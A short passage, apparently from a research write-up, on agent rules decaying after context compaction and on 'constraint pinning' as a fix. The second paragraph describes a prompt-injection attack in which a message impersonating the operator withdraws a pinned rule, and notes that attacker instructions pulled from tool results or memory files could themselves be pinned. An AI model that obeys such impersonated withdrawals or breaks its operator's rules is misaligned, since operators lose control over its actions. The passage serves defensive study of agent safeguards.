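Keeping the rule out of the summary helps. Rules in a system message that the software preserves did not decay. For other rules, Chen proposes constraint pinning, in which the software stores the rule separately and inserts it word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for every model, with and without the fixed attacks. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the context.

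Pinning a rule doesn't fully protect it from prompt injection. A message that impersonated the operator and withdrew the rule led to violations in 17% of runs, and labelling the pinned rule as the operator's own lowered this only to 10%. Software that collects rules automatically from tool results or memory files might also pin an attacker's instruction and restore it after every clean-up. Only text from sources that the attacker can't write to should be pinned.
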